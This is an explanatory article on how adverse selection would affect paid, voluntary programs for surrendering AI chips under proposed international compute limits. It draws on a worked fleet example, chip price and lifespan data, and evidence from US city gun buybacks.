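# Adverse selection in voluntary AI chip surrender programs

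## Paying owners to hand in AI chips: what has been proposed

In an AI chip surrender program, owners hand over AI chips, usually for payment, so that a government can destroy or monitor them. AI chips, or accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors built mainly to train or run AI models. If the program is voluntary, owners choose which chips to give up, so the main question is which ones they would hand in. An owner will probably hand in slow, old or faulty chips before working H100s.

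No government appears to run a program that pays owners to hand in AI chips. The existing proposals are a short passage in one draft treaty and a few related suggestions. Evidence on how owners behave has to come from government buybacks of guns and old cars, and from treaties under which states gave up tanks or chemical weapons.

### Adverse selection

Adverse selection occurs when the party who knows an item's worth chooses whether to offer it, so that the items on offer are worse than average. George Akerlof gave the classic account in his 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*, using second-hand cars. Sellers know whether their car is sound, but buyers can't tell, so they will pay only what an average car is worth. At that price, the owners of good cars keep them. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers lower their offers and more owners drop out.

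In Akerlof's numerical example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price *p* (up to 2), owners offer only cars of quality below *p*. Their average quality is *p*/2, which is worth 3*p*/4 to a buyer, less than the price, so nobody buys at any price.

Private buyers stop buying when quality falls, but a government running a surrender program keeps buying if it has promised to pay a published price. Adverse selection can happen even when officials can read the model number on each chip, because if the program pays the same for every model, owners will keep the good ones.

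The owner's reservation value, the lowest payment they would accept for a chip, determines whether they hand it in. This is roughly what the chip can still earn or sell for if it is in daily use, and close to zero if it is a dead card in a drawer. Under a flat payment, owners hand in all the chips whose reservation value is below the payment and no others.

Some of those chips were leaving service anyway. A program's additionality is the part of its effect that would not have happened without it, and paying for a server the owner meant to scrap next month adds almost nothing. For the same reason, the number of chips collected is a poor measure of success. The parties to an agreement on AI need to know the capability removed, meaning the working computing capacity that has left owners' hands. It is usually measured in H100-equivalents, so ten thousand dead cards would count as zero. One H100-equivalent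 is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, which can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

### Why anyone would want the chips back

Interest in collecting chips comes from proposals to limit AI training by international agreement. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips from a few suppliers, so hardware is easier to control than software or ideas.

Governments can attach conditions to chips before they leave the factory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would give each state-of-the-art chip a unique ID and an entry in a registry. Members would also restrict the access of countries outside the agreement to the most advanced AI chips. The agreement would exert pressure through future supply, so it does less about chips that somebody already owns.

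The fullest attempt to deal with those comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly four times the limit.

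A ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is low enough that old hardware matters. By the draft's arithmetic, a thousand H100-equivalents would reach it in under twelve days, a hundred in about four months, and sixteen in two years. The draft would require any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to operate in a monitored facility. Data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are and receive inspectors, while clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move into shared, secured sites. Software tracking won't work for chips already sold, because they lack the necessary firmware and their owners could decline an update that added it.

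### The compensation proposal

An appendix to the draft lists eleven methods of finding chips and bringing them in. One of them, "Storage and Compensation Programs", is described in about a hundred words. Governments could buy chips outright and place them in monitored facilities, or owners could keep control of their chips while housing them there, with incentives such as subsidized electricity. Governments might also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them and uses them secretly. The passage gives no prices, no budget and no rule about which chips an owner must bring. The version that Scher and colleagues presented at a conference in 2026 omits the appendices.

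The purchase and storage options would appeal to different owners. An outright purchase has to cover the chip's full reservation value. Under storage, the owner can keep earning money from permitted work, such as running existing models, and gives up only privacy, some convenience and the prohibited uses. A university lab might accept that in exchange for cheap electricity. Someone who wants the chips for a prohibited training run would lose the reason for having them, and no plausible electricity subsidy would make up for that. Adverse selection can therefore happen by the owner's intentions as well as by the quality of the chip.

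*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) contains the closest proposal to paying owners to hand in their chips. It suggests tax incentives or infrastructure support for owners of small quantities of chips, such as academic institutions and startups, if they move their chips into large data centers. It also suggests building public computing facilities cheap enough that these owners would not need their own chips, which would lower their reservation values without paying them for the chips.

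Both proposals aim at small owners, and Scher and colleagues explain why in the MIRI draft. They rate each of their eleven methods by the size of domestic cluster it would help a government find and consolidate. The table compares their ratings for compensation with those for satellite and aerial surveillance.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Deadline for registering clusters | Compensation programs | Satellites and aircraft |
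|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 days | Day 1 | no rating | very useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | no rating | very useful |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 | somewhat useful | somewhat useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | very useful | no rating |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | very useful | no rating |
| 1 | 32 years | never | no rating | no rating |

The ratings in the two right-hand columns run in almost opposite directions. A data center with 10,000 H100s has substations, a heat signature and a large footprint, so a government can find it and order its owner to comply. A rack of sixteen in a back room has none of these, so it helps if the owner has a reason to come forward. For the international task of convincing other states that a government has found all the chips on its territory, compensation is rated "somewhat useful" at every size from 16 to 100,000 chips. That seems about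 right, since the government can show purchase records to foreign inspectors, but payments would hardly bring in chips that the state itself is hiding for a secret project. All of these ratings are the authors' judgment and are not based on any trial.

The draft makes reporting compulsory above 16 H100-equivalents, and it gives compulsory reporting the top rating at every size down to that threshold. Above it, payment is an added incentive to do what owners are already required to do. Participation is really voluntary only for owners below the threshold, whose clusters the draft does not try to register, and for people who are willing to break the law and think they won't be caught.

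The draft also claims that compensation programs "could account for a large fraction of the total domestic consolidation effort", even though a table in the draft gives them no role in the largest data centers. The likely explanation is that effort depends on the number of clusters, and most clusters are small. The draft's projection assumes that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution (a few very large, a great many small), and it shows most chips being registered quickly but most clusters only much later. A program could therefore process most of the owners in a country but remove relatively little of the country's computing capacity.

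### How many chips there are, and who has them

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative AI chip sales at around 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch, a research organization, derives such figures from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Perhaps 16 million of the 20 million were running by then if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. At the 2025 price of an H100, buying all 20 million would cost over $600 billion. The actual cost would be lower because newer chips cost less per unit of capacity, but still high enough that nobody expects a cash offer to clear the big data centers.

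By Epoch AI's count, Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of total AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google had about a quarter of the total, roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta had 2.3 million. The best-known AI developers mostly rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, and that both own very little of the hardware. An offer to buy those chips would go to the cloud companies, and the lowest price they would accept would include the rent they would lose.

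The stock is also growing fast. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, reports growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports a 2.6-fold rise in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Even at the slower rate, a government that had bought every AI chip in the world in mid-2025 would have faced a new stock 1.6 times the size of the one it bought a year earlier. Buying existing chips makes sense only alongside control of new ones, which the MIRI draft also provides for.

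H100-equivalents measure a chip's peak speed, which is not the same as its usefulness. Epoch calculates them using 8-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic, though the ratio between two chips usually comes out the same either way. Nvidia's Blackwell generation made up half of the world's peak capacity by mid-2026 but about 73% of its capacity for running AI agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch's figures. One H100-equivalent of Blackwell therefore does about 2.7 times as much of that work as one H100-equivalent of the other chips, on average. If owners kept their Blackwells and handed in the rest, even a tally in H100-equivalents would overstate how much agent capacity the program had removed. The true gap may be narrower, because Epoch's index relies on a theoretical model of the hardware, and in a test with one real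 model a top Blackwell chip managed only about half the throughput that the index implied.

Small holders' share of the stock is much less certain. It is at most the 29% outside the five largest owners, and probably far less, because that figure includes specialist cloud companies, Chinese technology firms and SpaceXAI, which run large data centers of their own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a significant minority of chips to "Other" customers and leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese totals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* makes no explicit deduction for retired chips. This is reasonable for estimating the world's computing power, because old chips are a small part of it, but unhelpful for planning a buyback, because retired chips are the ones owners are most likely to hand in.

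There is only a rough guess at the size of the hidden stock. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. That is 0.5% to 5% of 20 million H100-equivalents, so a program could miss all of them and still report that it had accounted for nearly everything. But 100,000 H100s in one cluster would reach the draft's training ceiling in under three hours. The owners of smuggled chips paid smugglers' prices and took a legal risk to get them, so their reservation values are presumably among the highest of any owners. A payment that satisfies a university lab is therefore unlikely to bring in many of these chips.

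## What one owner would hand in at a flat price

At a flat price, an owner hands in every chip whose reservation value is below the payment. A chip's computing capacity affects that choice only through its reservation value, so the owner hands in a powerful chip only if the payment exceeds what the chip is worth to them. In total, the government pays the flat price times the number of chips it receives.

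The fleet below is fictional, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. One owner holds 1,000 boards, each a single accelerator mounted with its memory. The V100, A100, H100 and B200 belong to successive generations of Nvidia's data-center chips, oldest first. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo et al., 2026) lists their rated speeds as 125, 312, 989 and 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, respectively. Dividing each speed by the H100's 989 gives the board's capacity in H100-equivalents.

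| Board | Number | H100-equivalents each | H100-equivalents in all | Worth to owner, each | Owner's value per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed H100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | $200 | n/a |
| V100 | 200 | 0.13 | 26 | $300 | $2,300 |
| A100 | 300 | 0.32 | 96 | $4,000 | $12,500 |
| Working H100 | 250 | 1.0 | 250 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| B200 | 150 | 2.3 | 345 | $40,000 | $17,400 |
| Whole fleet | 1,000 | | 717 | $12.28 million in all | $17,100 |

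At a flat $5,000, the owner hands in every failed H100, every V100 and every A100, and keeps the rest. The program collects 60% of the boards but only 17% of the capacity. It pays $3 million, or about $24,600 per H100-equivalent, so buying working H100s at their full value of $20,000 would have been cheaper.

| Flat payment | Boards collected | Capacity removed (H100-equivalents) | Total paid | Paid per H100-equivalent |
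|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 10% | 0 | $25,000 | n/a |
| $1,000 | 30% | 26 (4%) | $300,000 | $11,500 |
| $5,000 | 60% | 122 (17%) | $3 million | $24,600 |
| $21,000 | 85% | 372 (52%) | $17.85 million | $48,000 |
| $41,000 | 100% | 717 (100%) | $41 million | $57,200 |

Raising the payment to $21,000 brings in the working H100s, which are worth $5 million to the owner. But the bill goes up by $14.85 million, because the government now also pays $21,000 for each dead card and each V100. The total of $17.85 million is more than the whole fleet is worth, and the owner still has 150 B200s with almost half of the original capacity. B200s are cheaper than H100s per unit of capacity, but the owner would give them up last because the payment is the same for every board. A price list by model or a quota on capacity would change that order.

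The MIRI draft would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations. By the draft's arithmetic, the full fleet could reach that cap in about 16 days. The remaining chips would need 20 days after the $5,000 program and 34 days after the $21,000 program.

### Four kinds of selection

The tables show selection among the chips in one fleet. This is the easiest kind for officials to notice, since they can read the model number on each board. But they can't tell how much the owner kept unless they know what it had at the start.

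Selection also happens among owners, and here a higher price may not help. Suppose ten owners each have a copy of this fleet and the government offers $41,000 a board. Nine sell everything, but the tenth sells nothing because it wants its boards for a forbidden training run. The program has collected 90% of the capacity, but the tenth owner can still reach the ceiling in 16 days. For owners like this, Scher and colleagues rely on mandatory reporting and intelligence work, including power consumption checks, whistleblower tips and short-notice inspections.

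Owners may also bring in chips they were about to get rid of. Data centers typically retire chips after about three years, around the time the warranty ends, according to Cao and colleagues. If the owner in the example had already planned to shred its V100s this year, 26 of the 122 H100-equivalents collected at $5,000 would have been destroyed anyway. The program would then have removed 96 additional H100-equivalents, at $31,250 each.

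Retired chips often go to a new user, however. Cao and colleagues built a working cluster entirely from second-hand parts, and SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports that a trading company opened a marketplace for those chips in July 2026. If the owner would have sold its V100s there, buying them does take capacity away from somebody. Additionality therefore depends on where the chips would have gone, and an owner who wants the payment has a reason to claim that the chips would have been used for years.

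The remaining kind, selection by hidden faults, is the closest to Akerlof's used cars. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied two and a half years of error logs from Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 Nvidia chips. Some faults froze a chip until engineers rebooted the machine. Errors on the links between chips crashed about two-thirds of the jobs that encountered them, and the rest finished normally. One memory fault continued for 17 days during testing because nobody was monitoring for it. A card with an intermittent fault like these could easily pass a quick test at a collection point. But the operator has the logs, which Delta's engineers use to identify chips that need replacing.

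Suppose that 20 of the 250 working H100s crash so often that they are worth only $8,000 each to the owner. At a flat price of $10,000 per chip, the owner would hand in those 20 and none of the reliable ones. An official who credited each chip at its nameplate rating, the performance it had when new, would record 20 H100-equivalents, even though the owner already valued those chips well below reliable ones.

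Buyers already pay to avoid this problem. Refurbished H100s, which a dealer has tested and certified, sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more than untested used ones, according to Hashrate Index, an industry site.

Some selection does no harm. Suppose two H100s are identical except that one runs all day and the other sits idle. The owner will hand in the idle one, but the program removes the same capacity either way, and it may pay less because idle chips have lower reservation values. Cui and colleagues found that Delta's H100s were busy only about 20% of the time on average, and some had never received a job, partly because they were newly installed. Collecting an idle chip won't slow the owner's current work, but it reduces what the owner could train later, which is what a limit on training is meant to restrict. The main risk is that a chip may be idle because it is faulty.

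### How realistic the values are

The results at $5,000 and $21,000 depend only on whether each type of board is worth more or less than the payment. An error in one of the invented values, however large, therefore changes the results only if it moves that value from one side of the payment to the other. Even a small error can do this when the value is close to the payment.

The example's price of $300 for a V100 is far too high, though the error is harmless. Cao and colleagues found 16-gigabyte V100s selling in batches for about $60 each in March 2026. At those prices, their 128-chip cluster would cost about $22,000 to build, including servers, while a government paying $5,000 a board would give $640,000 for the chips alone. Unless the program excluded boards bought after its announcement, dealers would buy V100s to surrender them.

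The same cluster is rated at about 16 H100-equivalents, roughly the MIRI draft's limit for unmonitored chips, and costs less than a twentieth as much as 16 H100s. So old chips can be a very cheap way to reach the limit in rated capacity, but their practical value depends on the job. Per rated H100-equivalent, the V100s delivered nearly half as much output as a real H100 when running a small language model with 8 billion parameters, but only about a twenty-seventh as much with a 70-billion-parameter model.

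The example is most sensitive to the price of the A100. Cao and colleagues give second-hand prices of $1,900 for the 40 GB version and $5,800 for the 80 GB version, though the two have the same rated speed. The example's invented price of $4,000 lies between them. If all 300 A100s were the 80 GB version, the owner would keep them when offered $5,000 per board. The program would then collect 30% of the boards and under 4% of the capacity, and would pay $57,700 per H100-equivalent. Asking prices vary even for the 40 GB version. Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, cites figures from $2,000 to about $7,800 and warns that they come from different sales channels and don't establish a market price.

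Age matters as well as model. Cao and colleagues fit second-hand prices from eBay listings with the curve

*V*(*t*) = *V*₀ × exp[−(*t*/*τ*)^*β*]

where *V*₀ is the launch price and *t* is the number of months since release. For the 40-gigabyte A100, *V*₀ is $12,000, *τ* is 61.7 months and *β* is 4.66. A *β* above 1 means that the decline speeds up with age. On this curve the board was worth about $8,800 after four years, $5,000 after five and $2,000 after nearly six. A $5,000 offer in May 2024 would have attracted hardly any of these boards, and the same offer two years later would have attracted most of them. The decline may since have slowed or stopped, however. Barkr, a firm that publishes a resale price index for AI chips, reports an 18% rise between July 2024 and March 2026 after holding the mix of models constant.

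A price of $20,000 for a working H100 is close to the reported resale prices. Cao and colleagues give $18,500, and *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, from the equipment disposal company HOBI, gives $15,000 to $20,000. If the H100's price rose 14% from its March level, it would exceed the example's $21,000 payment.

That may already have happened. Feeley's *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier. Meta owns many H100s, so he has an interest in saying this, but rental prices also rose. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts the price of a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. The cloud rate reached $3.28 on 7 September, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도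 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), a Korean news report that uses data from the trading platform Ornn. The level varies by measure. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a transaction price of $2.74 and a median advertised rate of $3.53.

Even at $2.35 an hour, an H100 that is always rented out earns about $20,600 a year. Part of that pays for the server, electricity and building. But an owner who already has a server and a building and expects two more years of such rents would want well over $21,000 for it. The reservation value is at least the resale price, and for busy chips in late 2026 it is probably much higher. If the owner kept its H100s, a flat price of $21,000 would buy only the 600 cheapest boards, at over $100,000 per H100-equivalent.

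The B200 value is the least certain. Cao and colleagues use $75,000, but that is one-eighth of the price of a complete eight-chip system, so it includes a share of the rest of the machine. In the September figures, a B200 rented for $6.75 an hour, about twice as much as an H100, which fits the invented values of $40,000 for a B200 and $20,000 for an H100. With either B200 value, the owner would keep the B200s at a flat price of $5,000 or $21,000.

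### Useful life and failure

Investors also disagree about how long AI chips last. Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected life, so assuming a longer life makes current profits look higher. Michael Burry, who bet against the American housing market before 2008, thinks the largest technology firms will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Meta lengthened the assumed life of most of its servers to 5.5 years in January 2025, which cut that year's depreciation by $2.92 billion, as Feeley notes. But Amazon shortened its figure from six years to five, according to Dr. Web's *Die KI-Bilanzlüge*.

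Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, argues that the survival of old chips doesn't prove the accounting right. The accounting also doesn't determine what price an owner would accept. He gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses if depreciated over four years and $5,000 if depreciated over eight. After two years, its book value would be $20,000 on the four-year schedule and $30,000 on the eight-year one. Selling it for $21,000 would then produce a reported gain of $1,000 on the first schedule or a loss of $9,000 on the second. A purely rational owner would ignore this difference, but a manager who worries about reported profits might not.

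Estimates of how long AI chips physically last differ widely. The lowest is one to three years under heavy use, which *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy center, CITP, attributes to an unnamed Google architect. TrendForce, a market research firm, repeated a similar claim from an unnamed architect at Google's parent company, Alphabet, but cautioned that it needed confirmation. Both claims appear to come from one source, and records of machines in use point to longer lives. Operators of the French supercomputer Jean Zay run chips intensively for five or six years and then use them for lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). Goedecke, a software engineer, cites a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired an A100 server.

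Developers stop training frontier models on chips well before the chips wear out. Across five designs from the V100 onward, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the last known frontier model trained on it. A buyback aimed at frontier training could therefore ignore a lot of old hardware, but one meant to enforce the MIRI draft's much lower ceiling would have to include it.

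The example probably has too many dead boards. A common estimate is that about 9% of AI chips fail each year, and Meta's figures, reported by Compute Law Blog, imply the same rate. Meta recorded 148 chip failures and 72 failures of the chips' memory during a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s. At 9% a year, an owner of 350 H100s would take about three and a half years to accumulate 100 dead ones, and would have to keep them all.

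Even 9% may overstate permanent losses, because an interruption doesn't always mean a dead chip. In a year of running 128 used V100s, Cao and colleagues recorded 58 incidents, and resets fixed 50 of them. Of the eight hardware failures, five were in ordinary processors, two in network cards and one in a V100. They calculated their annual failure rate of 6.25% by dividing all eight failures by the number of V100s. They had tested the chips and removed weak ones before starting, so an untested batch would presumably fail more often.

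Fewer dead boards would make little difference to the share of capacity collected. If only 10 of the 350 H100s had failed, the $5,000 program would collect 51% of the boards instead of 60%, and 15% of the capacity instead of 17%.

### If chip production stopped

An agreement that halted the production of AI chips would make existing ones more valuable. In notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, the drafters consider banning all new AI chips if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible, though they prefer to let production continue under monitoring. They also say that AI chips typically have a lifespan of only a few years, but a ban would lengthen it because owners often replace chips that still work.

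Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that each new generation of chips lowers what people will pay for the previous one. New chips also do more work per watt, so a data center with a limited power supply can earn more by replacing old chips than by keeping them. The article argued in December 2025 that H100 rents had already fallen close to running costs, but rents rose in 2026. Its reasoning about obsolescence still holds, and it implies that old chips would keep their value for longer if no new generation arrived. Owners would also be unable to buy newly made replacements for broken chips, so they would value spares, and even repairable dead boards, more highly.

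Something similar happened on a smaller scale in early 2026. Memory prices rose sharply, server makers raised their own prices by even more, and some operators delayed or abandoned new installations. SemiAnalysis thinks that the missing supply tightened the rental market, and that higher rents extend how long existing chips are worth running. Demand was also growing fast, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the increase in rents came from supply.

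The training limits in the same agreement would lower the chips' value, since nobody could lawfully use them for large training runs. But the MIRI draft would still allow owners to run existing models, and SemiAnalysis attributes much of the 2026 shortage to that use, so a halt would probably raise values overall. If it doubled the value of every working board in the example, the government would collect under 4% of the capacity at a flat price of $5,000 and 17% at $21,000. It would do better to buy before owners expected a halt.

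However, a halt would stop owners from replacing the chips they surrendered. Without one, the owner in the example could spend its $3 million on 75 new B200s at $40,000 each. Those chips would provide about 172 H100-equivalents, more than the 122 it gave up.

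## City gun buybacks in the United States

A city gun buyback works much like a flat-price chip program. For a few hours or a few weeks, police or a local group accept guns at a parking lot, church or police station and pay a fixed sum for each, often as a gift card. Cities or counties run nearly all of these programs, and participation is always voluntary (Charbonneau 2023, *Gun Buyback Programs in the United States*). The police usually ask no questions. Reuter and Mouzos (2003) explain that questions would make people less likely to bring in illegal weapons, which organizers most want.

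In 1974, Baltimore ran one of the earliest programs. *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?* (Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson, 2021) reports that the city paid $50 for any gun and collected about 13,500, including 8,400 handguns. When Baltimore asked for federal money to continue, the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration refused, arguing that people would buy guns for less than $50 and sell them to the police at a profit. Dealers might do the same with old V100s in a chip surrender program.

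Private buyers can also compete with the program for the more valuable guns. In Oregon, some waited outside buyback sites and made offers to owners before the owners reached the police, according to Wallace's *Could a national buyback program reduce gun violence in America?* (2019). These buyers presumably bought the guns worth more than the official payment and left the rest for the police.

### What people handed in

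The most direct evidence of selection comes from Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, which held buybacks from 1994 to 1996. *Missing the target* (Kuhn, Nie and colleagues, 2002) compared 941 handguns from these programs with 369 used in homicides and 125 used in suicides in Milwaukee from 1994 to 1997. The comparison covered type, caliber (roughly the width of the bullet) and manufacturer.

| | Buyback handguns | Homicide handguns | Suicide handguns |
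|---|---|---|---|
| Semiautomatic pistols | one third | two thirds | 40% |
| Small caliber | over 75% | 24% | 32% |
| From the two most common makers in the buyback | 30% | 5% (with suicides) | 5% (with homicides) |
| From makers that had gone out of business | 15% | 7% (with suicides) | 7% (with homicides) |

Semiautomatic pistols load the next round automatically after each shot. Most of the other buyback guns were revolvers. The gap was widest in caliber, with about three-quarters of the homicide handguns larger than small caliber, compared with at most a quarter of the buyback guns (235 of 941). All of these differences were statistically significant except the difference in pistols between the buyback guns and the suicide guns. The share made by defunct companies also suggests that the buyback guns were older.

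So the program mostly failed to collect the kinds of handgun used in killings. The comparison doesn't quite show that owners handed in their worst guns, because Kuhn and colleagues had no record of which guns the same people kept. Someone who handed in an old .22 revolver would count the same whether it was their only gun or they had kept a new pistol.

In 1993, Sacramento, California, offered basketball tickets for guns, and nearly a quarter of the guns it received did not work, as Wallace notes. The Journalist's Resource (2020) reports that the program had 127 participants. Researchers heard from 92 of them, and nearly half said they worried that children might find the gun. Afterwards, 41% had no gun left, while some of those who still owned guns kept them loaded and within easy reach.

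Broken guns were rarer in Seattle, which gave each participant a $50 voucher in 1992 however many guns they brought. In *Money for Guns*, Callahan, Rivara and Koepsell (1994), who received survey forms from 500 participants, reported that 83% of the guns worked and that they didn't know whether another 14% did. A flat payment therefore doesn't always bring in mostly broken guns. But participants were older than the people organizers worried about most. Their average age was 51, and 21% were over 69. Only 2.4% were under 21, although the city had started the program after three teenagers were shot in one weekend.

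Two-thirds of the Seattle participants kept other guns, and one still had 42. When Callahan and colleagues asked participants why they took part, one reason 73% gave was wanting a safe way to get rid of a gun. Only 5% said the gun was useless. About 15% of the guns had originally cost more than $100, at least twice the voucher's value, but their owners no longer wanted them. A gun's reservation value can fall to zero even if it still works, especially if the owner inherited it or is afraid of it.

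A few participants planned to replace the guns they sold. In Seattle, 3% said they would spend the money on another gun or give it to the National Rifle Association, which opposes most gun control. *Specialists cool on calls to revive gun buybacks* (Latour, 2000) reports that in St. Louis, participants with at least two arrests were three times as likely as law-abiding participants to say they would buy a new weapon. The people whose guns the city had most reason to want were therefore more likely to say they would replace them.

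### What changed in Boston

Boston tried both an open offer and a restricted one. In 1993 it accepted any type of gun, and only about half of those it received were handguns, the type most often used in violent crime. Latour reports that a Harvard study found nearly 75% of the guns from the 1993 and 1994 buybacks were made before 1968, which made them at least 25 years old.

In 2006 Boston offered a $200 gift card for a working handgun and nothing for a rifle, a shotgun or a broken gun. It also required proof of residency, advertised in high-crime areas and set up drop-off points in places such as churches. Wallace, citing a 2013 evaluation by Anthony Braga and Garen Wintemute, says more than 85% of the guns surrendered this time were handguns.

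The Phoenix, a local newspaper, obtained the police inventory and published it in *Guns of Boston* (2006). The inventory lists 1,027 items, of which 840 (82%) were handguns. Leaving out 49 BB guns and similar items raises the share to 86%, which probably explains the published figure. The inventory also includes 104 rifles and shotguns, which their owners handed in even though the city paid nothing for them. However, the mayor announced that the city had received exactly the kind of guns it wanted, and Ferrazares and colleagues describe all of the guns as handguns.

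The new rules changed the mix of guns, but Boston paid the same for every working handgun, so owners now selected among handguns rather than between rifles and handguns. About 43% of the handguns were .22 or .25 caliber, and many of these were worth far less than $200. Only about 25 were 9mm semiautomatics, which the Phoenix describes as among the most common weapons in shootings. Semiautomatic pistols of all calibers made up 38% of the handguns, little more than the one-third in Milwaukee.

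However, a senior Boston police officer told the Phoenix that criminals had recently been carrying more small-caliber guns and revolvers, so the cheap guns may have been more like the ones used in crime than they seemed. The city also changed the locations and advertising at the same time as the payment rules, so it is impossible to say how much of the change since 1993 came from the rules.

Shootings in Boston fell by 14% the following year. But the buyback was part of a wider campaign against violence, so the drop is weak evidence of how the collected guns would have been used.

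### Tiered payments in Long Beach

Other cities pay more for some guns than for others. At a 2022 buyback in Long Beach, California, participants received gift cards worth $50 for a broken gun, $100 for a working handgun, rifle or shotgun, and $200 for a working assault weapon. The office of county supervisor Janice Hahn, which paid for the gift cards, reported these amounts in *252 Firearms collected at Gun Buy-Back with Supervisor Hahn and LBPD* (2022).

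The city used the same tiers in 2023. Long Beach Police Department's *293 Guns Turned In at LBPD Gun Buy Back Event* (2023) reports 29 guns in the $50 tier, 257 in the $100 tier and seven in the $200 tier. The gift cards cost about $28,550 in total. Paying a flat $100 for each of the same guns would have cost $29,300, so the tiers reduced the total by less than 3%.

Organizers later raised the top payment, from $200 for an assault rifle in 2024 (Long Beach Police Department, *190 Guns Turned In at Gun Buy Back Event on June 29*) to $300 in 2025 (Long Beach Police Department, *311 Guns Turned In at Gun Buy Back Event on June 28*). The figures for 2026 come from the Office of Supervisor Janice Hahn's *Hahn Sets New Record with 430 Firearms Collected* (2026).

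| Year | Payment for an assault rifle | Guns collected | Assault rifles | Share | Homemade guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $200 | 293 | 7 | 2.4% | 2 |
| 2024 | $200 | 190 | 11 | 5.8% | 15 |
| 2025 | $300 | 311 | 18 | 5.8% | 50 |
| 2026 | $300 | 430 | 28 | 6.5% | 50 |

The number of assault rifles rose after the payment went up, but so did the number of other guns, and assault rifles made up the same share in 2025 as in 2024. Their share had more than doubled the year before, when the price didn't change. With so few rifles and a different location each year, these events can't show how owners respond to price. Still, paying two or three times as much for assault rifles didn't make them a large share of the guns turned in. One likely reason is that $300 is still too low. Ferrazares and colleagues note that even a used gun can easily cost more than $500. The ordinary tier may also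 have become more attractive in 2026, since Long Beach Post's *More than 400 firearms turned in during gun buyback in Long Beach* gives it as $150 rather than $100.

The homemade guns include "ghost guns", which have no serial numbers, and "zip guns", which are crude improvised weapons. The 2025 offer of $200 for a ghost gun raises a different problem, because someone could profit by building a cheap one and handing it in. The police counts don't show whether anyone did this. The police listed two ghost guns in 2025 and 50 in 2026, but they also listed 48 zip guns in 2025 and none in 2026, so they may just have started labeling zip guns as ghost guns.

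### The effect on gun crime

In the largest study of whether buybacks reduce gun crime, Ferrazares and colleagues identified 339 buybacks in 277 cities between 1991 and 2015. Their main crime analysis uses 94 buybacks in 43 cities, because many police forces did not supply the detailed monthly records it needed.

The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in gun crime after a city's buyback with the change over the same months in cities without one, so that a nationwide rise or fall cancels out. They also adjusted for population, income, gun laws and police resources. The comparison works only if gun crime would have followed similar trends in both groups of cities without a buyback. This is more plausible because the trends were similar beforehand.

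*Have US gun buyback programs misfired?*, by Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson, found no evidence that buybacks reduced gun crime. The 2025 journal version rules out a fall of more than 1.2% in the first year, with 95% confidence. Gun suicides and gun homicides did not fall either, and cities with larger buybacks did no better.

Gun crime rose by about 7% in the first two months after a buyback. Ferrazares and colleagues suggest that criminals may have thought their victims were less likely to be armed. But a 7% rise amounts to at most two extra crimes, and a more cautious statistical test showed that it could easily have been due to chance.

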